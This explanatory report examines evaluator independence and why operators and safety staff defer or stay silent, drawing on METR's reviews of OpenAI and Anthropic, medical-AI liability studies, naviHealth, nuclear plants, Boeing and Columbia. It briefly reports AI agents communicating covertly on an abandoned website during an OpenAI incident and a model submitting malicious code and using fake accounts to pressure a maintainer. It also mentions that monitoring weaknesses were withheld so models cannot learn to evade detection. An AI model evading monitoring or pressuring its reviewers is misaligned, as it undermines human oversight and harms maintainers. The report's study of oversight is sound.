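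The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for six days in all, and nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth. The investigators at first had about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196. The private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others.

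On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman about "reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing of these failures". Citing the New York Times, Blumenthal (2026) complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed access to only one week of data. He asked whether the company had refused any of METR's requests, and called for mandatory independent audits.

METR's account largely supports the complaint. The official scope covered 18 days, but almost all the records came from the last seven. The restriction mattered because other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents calling themselves OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. The letter doesn't mention that OpenAI was willing to extend the visits and supply more data, which METR praised. OpenAI seems to have shared evidence freely about the week it wanted examined and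 been much more restrictive about everything else.

None of this shows that METR was afraid, but in a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

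The footnote is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure on an evaluator's text. It would describe a chilling effect if the investigators softened a sentence to protect METR's own access, but softening it so that the next company will also open its records may be a reasonable judgement about public safety. The investigators mention both considerations and may not have been able to separate them.

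### METR's criticism of Anthropic

Evaluators who depend on a developer for access can still criticize it publicly, as METR did in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They could easily have left that criticism out, since they agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion.

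Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after reading the company's comments.

It probably helped that Anthropic paid METR no fee that it could withhold. METR also does not depend on one developer, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had some evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism, too. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, and Anthropic continued to work with METR. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, so a veto five days later would have been embarrassing.

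The case shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer it depends on. It is weaker evidence about a small firm with one large client, or a developer that cares less about its reputation for safety. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR is not independent enough, because Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a workplace with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The October review is good evidence against the suspicion that METR would never criticise Anthropic harshly, but it does not resolve the concern about revocable access.

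The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of its public report, which led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had a reasonable motive for withholding details of these weaknesses, since a future model could learn from them how to avoid detection. But anyone who relied on the public report would have been too optimistic, with no way to discover this if METR had kept quiet. Readers also can't tell whether METR judged the examples too harshly or too leniently.

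In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for this reason that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. If they publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a demanding evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra, who co-wrote the Hugging Face report but was expressing a personal view, accepts that companies will need some redactions.

Those redactions can be large, as METR's next work at Anthropic showed. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company supplied extensive non-public data and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help competitors develop AI faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated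 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under similar terms, METR again disagreed with the company in part. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the developer could do to the text | What happened |
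|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face incident (August) | About 1,300 records, agents' messages and interviews with staff | Redact non-public information | Some redactions; METR disclosed the important ones |
| Anthropic, misalignment review (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part | No redactions; strong criticism |
| Anthropic, AI research assessment (November) | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted; main conclusions published |

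The number of redactions is a poor measure of how free an evaluator is, because it can depend on how much the evaluator has seen. Anthropic redacted nothing in a case where METR had seen little, but redacted a great deal in another where METR had seen far more.

### Telling fear from lack of access

An evaluator without access cannot discover a fault, while one deterred by legal or commercial risk could discover or report it but chooses not to. Either may publish the same reassuring report. METR could not have described events outside the period OpenAI let it study, however willing its staff were to report them.

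Disclosing the terms of an evaluation helps readers distinguish a developer's restrictions from an evaluator's own omissions. If an evaluator lists what it asked for and what the developer refused, readers can see which gaps the developer caused. It is harder to find out what an evaluator chose to omit, even from earlier drafts. Comparing the 100 quotations in METR's private report with the 30 in its public one reveals a restriction that OpenAI imposed. But if a finding appeared in the investigators' notes and not in the private report, they may have dropped it out of fear or just because they had better evidence.

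The problems also need different remedies. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident, read complete records, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. These powers would have helped with the missing weeks, but they would not make an evaluator bolder if the developer could still end the relationship after a critical report. The interviews also depend on staff being willing to talk, and they may be less willing now that OpenAI has dismissed METR's own technical contact.

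A developer can also get favourable reports without frightening anyone, by choosing who evaluates its models. Suppose five honest evaluators disagree about how much evidence a safety claim needs, and the developer invites only the least demanding one. That evaluator reports what it believes, and the four stricter ones never see the model. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One of those it has chosen is Accenture, a consultancy that also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Even if Accenture is perfectly candid, Anthropic's choice of evaluator could affect how favourable the report is.

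## Why operators defer to the system they supervise

An operator who thinks an AI system is wrong can often correct it immediately, without persuading a board or publishing a report. Many may still defer to the system, like the benefits officer who rejected a claim they believed, because they can face worse consequences for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly accepting its output.

### The override threshold

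The choice is a narrower version of the decision whether to speak up. Let q be the chance, in the operator's judgement, that the system's output is wrong. An operator who accepts a wrong output bears a personal cost F, such as a reprimand, and an operator who overrides a correct output bears a cost O. If correct decisions cost nothing, accepting has an expected cost of q · F and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − q) · O. Overriding is safer for the operator only if

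q · F > (1 − q) · O

which simplifies to

q > O / (O + F)

If a wrong override and a wrong acceptance have equally bad consequences, the threshold for overriding is 50% confidence that the system is wrong, so the operator can do what they think is right. If the consequences of a wrong override are nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%.

Suppose a benefits officer overrides the software only when at least 90% sure that it is wrong. The software has marked 100 claims as fraud, and the officer has read the files and correctly judges that each claimant has an 80% chance of being honest. The officer still rejects all 100 claims, about 80 of them wrongly.

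F and O measure what happens to the officer, which may have little to do with the harm to claimants. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit may be unable to pay the rent, but if they don't appeal, the officer's manager never learns of the mistake. An auditor is more likely to find the opposite mistake, a fraudulent claim that the officer approved against the software's advice.

Some employers also make staff justify every override in writing. If e is the burden of writing the justification, which the operator bears even when the override is right, the threshold becomes (O + e) / (O + F).

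| Cost of a wrong override (O) | Cost of a wrong acceptance (F) | Effort of any override (e) | Operator overrides if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100%, so never |

Paperwork alone can stop operators from overriding a system, even if the employer punishes wrongly overriding it and wrongly accepting its output equally. An operator who would mainly be blamed for accepting errors may instead override a good system on a slight suspicion.

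If the software is usually more accurate than an employer's staff, the staff have good reason to take its record into account when they estimate q. The employer might also use that accuracy to defend a high threshold, but it justifies an extra penalty for wrong overrides only if staff remain overconfident after seeing the record.

### Misplaced trust and defensive deference

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much and check it too little. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a 2026 paper on AI in medicine, cites studies suggesting that clinicians under time pressure accept AI results without analysing them properly. Automation bias makes an operator's estimate of q too low, whereas an operator who defers defensively may estimate q accurately but still go along with the system because the threshold is too high.

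An operator who agrees with the system and one who disagrees but fears the consequences of overriding it may both click "accept", so their decisions look the same in a log. To tell them apart, an employer could ask operators to record their own judgement before they see the system's output, then ask them privately afterwards whether they still believed that judgement when they accepted the output. Researchers can also change the consequences of disagreeing while keeping the system's output the same, and see whether operators override it more often.

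*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes a small experiment of this kind. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI advice in the first session. In later sessions they received results that they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had written these results and made 12 of them wrong. The researchers said before one session that the AI results would be deleted, and before another that the results would be kept on file.

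| Radiologists' mistakes on the X-rays with wrong AI results | No AI | AI results deleted | AI results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Unnecessary follow-up scans (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

Most of the increase occurred even when the radiologists expected no record of the AI's advice, which suggests they had changed their minds. Some of that trust may have been reasonable, since advice from a fairly accurate tool will occasionally mislead a sensible person. Keeping a record added 5.5 percentage points to the rate of unnecessary follow-ups, about a sixth of the total increase. It also seemed to increase missed cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant.

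Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists think it is safer to agree with an AI when its advice is kept on file. The participants in their experiment were probably less afraid to disagree than they would be in practice, because nobody could sue them. The experiment is also weak evidence of the size of the effect, because the analysis included only five radiologists.

### Nurses and sepsis alerts

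*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe was sure the algorithm had failed to allow for the patient's leukaemia, but hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol after an alert. She needed a doctor's approval to override it, and said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as required, and the alert proved false.

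Beebe's account fits the threshold well, because following the protocol would have protected her even if the alert was wrong. But she also represented a nurses' union that campaigns against some hospital AI, and one false alarm does not show that the rule was bad. Sepsis can kill quickly, so a hospital may reasonably accept many unnecessary blood tests to catch one real case. The hospital could still let nurses record disagreement without risking discipline.

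Some nurses are not allowed to override the algorithms they work with. In a 2023 survey by the union National Nurses United, 24% of 1,042 nurses said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' interests. Of those, 31% said they were not allowed to override it, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. Protection from discipline would not help nurses whose employers forbid overrides. Nurses in California and New York City have since demonstrated against unregulated algorithmic tools, according to Scientific American.

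### naviHealth's length-of-stay target

Staff at UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, could formally disagree with an algorithm but allegedly risked their jobs if they did so too often. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing-home rehabilitation for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older people. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay.

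In 2023 the health news site STAT investigated how naviHealth used these estimates. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that naviHealth required case managers to meet a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, then narrowed the target to 1%. When employees argued that patients needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Staff who did not stay close to the predictions could lose their jobs, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry *Denied by AI*.

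The 1% target applied to patients' stays overall, so a case manager could in theory balance a longer stay against a shorter one, but this would have been difficult. If a case manager had 20 patients with predicted stays of 16.6 days each, or 332 days in all, the target would allow a total difference of about three days. Giving one patient five extra days would break it unless other patients left earlier than predicted.

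UnitedHealth disputes this account of how it used the program. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesperson said that the predictions "are estimates only" and that the company does not use them to decide coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it, and they use nH Predict to help plan a patient's discharge and schedule reviews. If a coordinator cannot tell whether Medicare's rules cover further care, the memorandum says, one of about 122 physicians decides without relying on the program.

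However, a record obtained by the STAT reporters Ross and Herman suggests that the prediction and the decision were not completely separate. Two days before a patient named Walter lost coverage, a naviHealth physician cited the program's estimate of 16.6 days while arguing that Walter no longer qualified. The physician may have reached that conclusion independently, and Walter had a different insurer, which had hired naviHealth.

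Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims but let them argue that the company had broken a contractual promise to have clinical staff and physicians make its coverage decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about the kind of care at issue. The records go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth began using the AI program, and could show whether the program changed what staff risked by disagreeing with it. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that such material does not become public, so outsiders may never read it.

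The order also mentions a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company handed the whole review process to naviHealth at the same time, so the finding doesn't show that the program or fear of discipline caused the increase.

No court has decided whether naviHealth pressured its staff or used the program to deny care. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (September 2026) denies the allegations and points out that the court has not certified the case as a class action.

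### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Doctors also have to consider how a court would judge them if a patient came to harm. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of American adults to imagine a cancer patient whose doctor was advised by an AI system to give either a standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. About 2,000 people took part, and 1,356 remained after exclusions for failed comprehension checks or other problems.

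Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent. A higher rating means less blame.

| Doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
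|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Because the patient always came to harm, the ratings compare the blame for accepting bad advice with the blame for rejecting good advice. When the AI recommended standard care, every group judged rejection more harshly, which gives doctors a legal reason to defer. When it recommended an unusual dose, giving standard care instead did not reduce the blame. The 2020 participants slightly preferred doctors who accepted the advice, while the later groups judged both decisions about equally. The threshold for unusual advice may therefore be close to 50%.

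Rejecting standard advice also meant giving an unusual dose, which people may dislike regardless of what the AI recommended. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose avoids this problem. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 1.22 points lower if the AI had recommended a different one. In 2023, the difference among Americans was 0.42 points. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two surveys also worded the question differently.

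Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. In the brain case, about 56% sided with the patient when the scenario did not mention AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed the bleed and participants learned how often its all-clears were wrong, a third sided with the patient.

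This pattern of blame gives radiologists a reason to defer to an AI's alarms but not to its all-clears. Suppose missing a bleed that the AI found is nine times as bad for the radiologist as ordering an unnecessary scan. The radiologist will then dismiss an alarm only if they are more than 90% sure that it is false. Participants blamed the radiologist about two-thirds as often when the AI had missed the bleed too, so suppose that mistake is six times as bad as an unnecessary scan. The radiologist will then order a scan despite an all-clear if they see more than a 14% chance of a bleed (1 / (1 + 6) ≈ 0.14).

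In both situations, fear of a lawsuit leads to more scans, so that fear cannot easily explain why radiologists in the earlier X-ray experiment missed more cancers after a false all-clear. They probably trusted the AI too much.

Hospitals may be able to reduce the penalty for disagreeing with an AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 follow-up in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had wrongly dismissed an AI's alarm. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the alarm, nearly 75% of jurors found a failure of duty. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Reading every scan twice takes time, but the first reading would also give the hospital a record of what the radiologist thought before the AI could influence them.

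Mock jurors read a short case description alone, while real jurors hear rival experts and argue with each other, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. Real cases involving AI are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, reports that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study about psychiatry, were already wary of the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

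### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. The operator is the person closest to the failure but may have had little control over it. Elish's examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

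In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but she was the only one to face criminal punishment for a failure that investigators had also traced to the company.

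*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same concern to medicine, where clinicians could become legally liable for errors they had little power to prevent.

Operators defer more when they can put some of the blame for an accident on the system if they followed it, but must take all the blame if they overrode it. A moral crumple zone, where the operator takes the blame for every accident, does not necessarily increase deference. The operator is blamed for wrongly accepting the system's output as well as for wrongly overriding it, and if both penalties rise equally, the threshold for overriding stays the same.

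The experiment in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) is consistent with part of this reasoning. In it, 96 Chinese physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if the AI disagreed. Those who read that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% in a control group. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers agreed with the AI more often, and their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Their accuracy was 49.6%, although the difference from the control group could have been due to chance.

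The physicians who were reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI were the most accurate group, at 71.7%. They also agreed with the AI more often than the control group did, so frequent agreement is not always a sign of poor oversight. Each group had only 24 physicians and none faced real liability, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that employers can improve oversight merely by telling operators they are responsible.

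### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that most rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people generally can't do well. Such policies can make matters worse by reassuring the public about a faulty system and letting the agency blame the official who failed to catch the error. Before the public reviews a plan to use an algorithm, Green would require the agency to justify that use and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works.

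If Green is right, removing the penalty for overrides will help only operators who can recognise an error. The X-ray experiment supports this concern, since most of the added mistakes would have occurred whether or not the AI's advice stayed on file. But operators such as Beebe sometimes recognise a false output, and an employer that discourages them from acting on it loses a working check. An agency could gather the evidence Green wants by planting known errors, as a company could plant faults to test its safety staff.

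### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act gives operators of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, a stronger formal position than many have now. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

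These articles would make it hard for an employer to forbid overrides, but they do much less to stop one from allowing overrides and punishing mistaken ones. A benefits office could give an officer authority to reject the software's advice, then mark the officer down for rejecting it more often than colleagues do. The officer might argue that this denies them the "necessary support", but the Act does not define the phrase or expressly protect someone who overrides a system in good faith. Stop-work authority offers stronger protection because it includes a promise of no penalty.

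Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2026, employers still had time to decide how to treat staff who override a system and turn out to be wrong.

### Pressure from AI agents

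AI agents can also pressure the people who review their work. The UK AI Security Institute reported that, during a test in July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. There is still little evidence that such pressure makes human reviewers less willing to object.

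## Evidence from nuclear plants, aviation, spaceflight and hospitals

Older industries have had decades, and several disasters, to study why safety staff keep quiet. Nuclear power has the most explicit rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, treats a workforce that is afraid to speak up as a safety problem even if nothing has gone wrong with the reactor.

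### The safety conscious work environment

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects every plant to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. In a chilled work environment, that fear has spread beyond one person to a shift, a department or a level of staff. In a policy statement, the NRC (1996) warned that retaliation against one worker can deter others from raising concerns.

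The federal rule 10 CFR 50.7 forbids a company with a reactor licence, or its contractor, from dismissing employees or worsening their pay or conditions in retaliation for "protected activities" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Employee protection*, 2011). These include reporting a possible violation to the employer or the NRC, and refusing to take part in one. The rule also bars employment agreements that discourage staff from taking concerns to the NRC. OpenAI's old exit agreements would have been hard to reconcile with such a rule. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine or the loss of the licence, according to the NRC (2007).

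However, the NRC acknowledges in its guidance that no regulation requires a company to maintain a safety conscious work environment. A plant whose operators are all afraid to speak up may therefore be breaking no rule, unless the NRC can prove that managers retaliated against a particular person or broke some other requirement.

### How the NRC finds a chilled workplace

Nuclear workers can take a concern directly to the NRC, which calls it an allegation. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, a site with two reactors gets a closer review if its workers submit more than three times the median number of allegations for all sites. The median in 2024 was three, and two sites exceeded the resulting threshold of nine: St. Lucie in Florida, with 20 allegations, and Quad Cities in Illinois, with 11.

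The NRC used allegations to decide where to ask questions, but it could find out whether people were afraid only by interviewing them. At St. Lucie, inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had chilled the department, and that most operators would not raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. Twelve employees from other departments said they felt free to speak, so a survey of the whole plant could have hidden the problem. At Quad Cities, inspectors held interviews and focus groups with 179 people and found an adequate environment for raising safety concerns.

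Individual cases of retaliation are harder to establish. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had confirmed none of the previous year's discrimination complaints, although most of those that merited investigation were still open. Of the closed complaints that had initially seemed plausible, 83% had ended because the employee withdrew. Some of these employees may have become afraid to continue, and others may have found a new job or decided the process wasn't worth the trouble.

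When the NRC concludes that a workplace is chilled and needs correction, it typically sends the company a "chilling effect letter". It sent none in 2024, despite its findings at St. Lucie.

### The Watts Bar case

Watts Bar is a two-reactor plant in Tennessee owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility. On 11 November 2015 its operators were restarting one reactor after maintenance. A valve repair had closed the normal route for letting water out of the cooling system. The next scheduled step would close a second route, leaving only a small backup, and the operators doubted that it could control the water level. They told the outage control centre, which managed the schedule, about their doubts. Staff there urged them to continue, and the shift manager ordered them to.

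The water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the coolant under pressure, then rose out of control. The operators took more than an hour to stop it, and did so by reopening the second route in a way that no written procedure allowed. They didn't record the rise or how they stopped it in the plant's logs.

This account comes from the NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2020), a letter of preliminary findings. According to the letter, the shift manager later indicated that others had talked him into proceeding, that senior managers had really made the decision, and that he had not told the NRC this. If so, he deferred to his superiors and then censored himself when the regulator asked. He had a motive to blame senior managers, though, and his statements contradicted what he had told investigators. But he was not the only source for the operators' reluctance, which one of their supervisors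 had described in an internal interview.

TVA's own review of the event is a documented case of a softened report, whereas the evidence for softened reports at AI companies is mostly inference. The draft blamed both the control room and the outage control centre. The final version dropped the findings against the centre and did not mention that the operators had objected. Any operator who read it would have learned that the operators got no credit for objecting and that the control room was blamed anyway.

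Warning signs dated back to at least 2009, when the NRC ordered TVA to improve its treatment of staff who raised concerns, after the company demoted a mechanic at another plant for doing so. In a 2013 survey, Watts Bar ranked in the bottom tenth of the industry for its safety conscious work environment. In January 2016 somebody called the operations department chilled and hostile in a complaint to the hotline of TVA's inspector general, an internal watchdog. The inspector general investigated and told the NRC.

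The NRC had been interviewing staff since late 2015. In its letter of 23 March 2016, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*, it concluded that operators did not feel free to raise concerns with management because they feared retaliation and felt that managers were not addressing their concerns. The NRC had found no serious safety violation at that point. It gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan and asked for an assessment by people from outside the operations department, an explanation of how well the 2009 order was working, and a way to measure whether any new remedies succeeded. It also asked TVA to tell its workforce about the letter.

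TVA replied in April with 51 corrective actions. It described a "degraded work environment" in a small part of the operations department and blamed this largely on poor communication by middle managers. In its view, employees' perceptions of retaliation had no valid basis. The TVA Office of the Inspector General hired consultants to check TVA's analysis and included their report in its *Request for Final Action* (2017). After reviewing more than 400 interviews, the consultants called the analysis incomplete and inadequate. They attributed the chill to harassment, intimidation and retaliation by several of the site's senior leaders, and doubted that the corrective actions would last because none dealt with employees' distrust of those leaders.

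The consultants did not interview a random sample of staff, so the interviews cannot show how many people were afraid. TVA disputed the consultants' methods but generally accepted their recommendations and acknowledged that management had helped cause the problem. NRC inspectors also found in autumn 2016 that the weaknesses extended well beyond the operations department.

Workers at Watts Bar made 34 allegations to the NRC in 2016, the most of any plant in the country. The monthly rate rose from 2.25 in the first eight months to 4 in the last four, after TVA had begun many of its corrective actions. The inspector general considered this a bad sign, since people who trust their managers have less need to approach a regulator. The NRC's letter may instead have encouraged workers to come forward.

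The NRC pursued TVA in three cases, but only one fine survived.

| Case | Penalty first proposed | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to check disciplinary actions for retaliation, as the 2009 order required | None | Settlement in 2017 with a list of corrective actions |
| The November 2015 startup and what TVA told the NRC afterwards | $903,471 | $303,471, all for inaccurate information |
| Alleged retaliation against two former TVA employees | $606,942 | Withdrawn |

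In the first case, the NRC (2017) reported that the failure lasted from November 2014 to August 2016. Under its settlement, TVA would face no violation notice or fine, according to the Associated Press (2017). In the second, the NRC (2020) also cited two managers and a plant operator personally. In its *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021), the NRC upheld all five violations but accepted that three were not wilful, and cut the fine by $600,000. TVA did not contest the remaining $303,471.

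The third case was about retaliation itself. The NRC (2020) found that TVA had acted against two employees after they raised concerns about a chilled work environment. In November 2021, an NRC licensing board ruled for TVA on three of the four alleged violations and part of the fourth. The NRC then withdrew the entire case (NRC, *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*).

Even a powerful regulator with an explicit ban on retaliation therefore found it much easier to penalise TVA for misleading it than for frightening its staff. The remaining fine was trivial for a utility with revenue of about $10 billion a year. The public letter and repeated inspections probably put more pressure on TVA. The inspections went on for years, and *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant* describes the NRC still checking on progress in October 2018. By 2024 the plant's workers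 were making four allegations a year, close to the national median. The workplace had probably improved, although a low count could also mean that workers had given up making them.

### Boeing's delegated safety staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to approve the company's designs and inspect its aircraft on the agency's behalf, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Their position resembles that of a safety researcher inside an AI company, but they have more formal authority.

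Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A congressional committee published the figures in its investigation of the 737 MAX, whose two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The survey took place before both crashes, so hindsight cannot explain the answers. But people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond, and the survey does not show how often anyone approved work they would otherwise have rejected.

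In 2020 the FAA proposed $1.25 million in fines, alleging that managers at Boeing's South Carolina factory had pressured or interfered with the delegated staff. The following year, about a third of a small sample of these employees reported problems to the FAA, including difficulty being open with the agency.

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review by an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel examined seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed over 250 people. It found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the delegated unit, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first. Some employees also doubted that they could use Boeing's safety reporting systems without reprisal. The panel did not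 measure how often retaliation happened.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee from outside the inspector's unit had pressed a delegated inspector to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The inspector had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. A proposed fine is not a final ruling, but if the allegation is correct, the inspector knew the right answer and had the authority to give it, and still came under pressure from someone with a deadline.

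Boeing reported that submissions to its internal safety portal rose by more than 500% in early 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Staff may have found more faults or become more willing to report them. Edmondson faced the same ambiguity when well-led hospital units recorded more errors.

### The unsent email about Columbia

On 16 January 2003, shortly after the space shuttle Columbia took off, foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, asked for outside help to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers stopped the effort to get the pictures. On 22 January Rocha drafted an email in which he called this decision "bordering on irresponsible" and recalled the posters around NASA that read, "If it's not safe, say so." He showed the draft to a colleague but did not send it. Columbia broke apart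 as it returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

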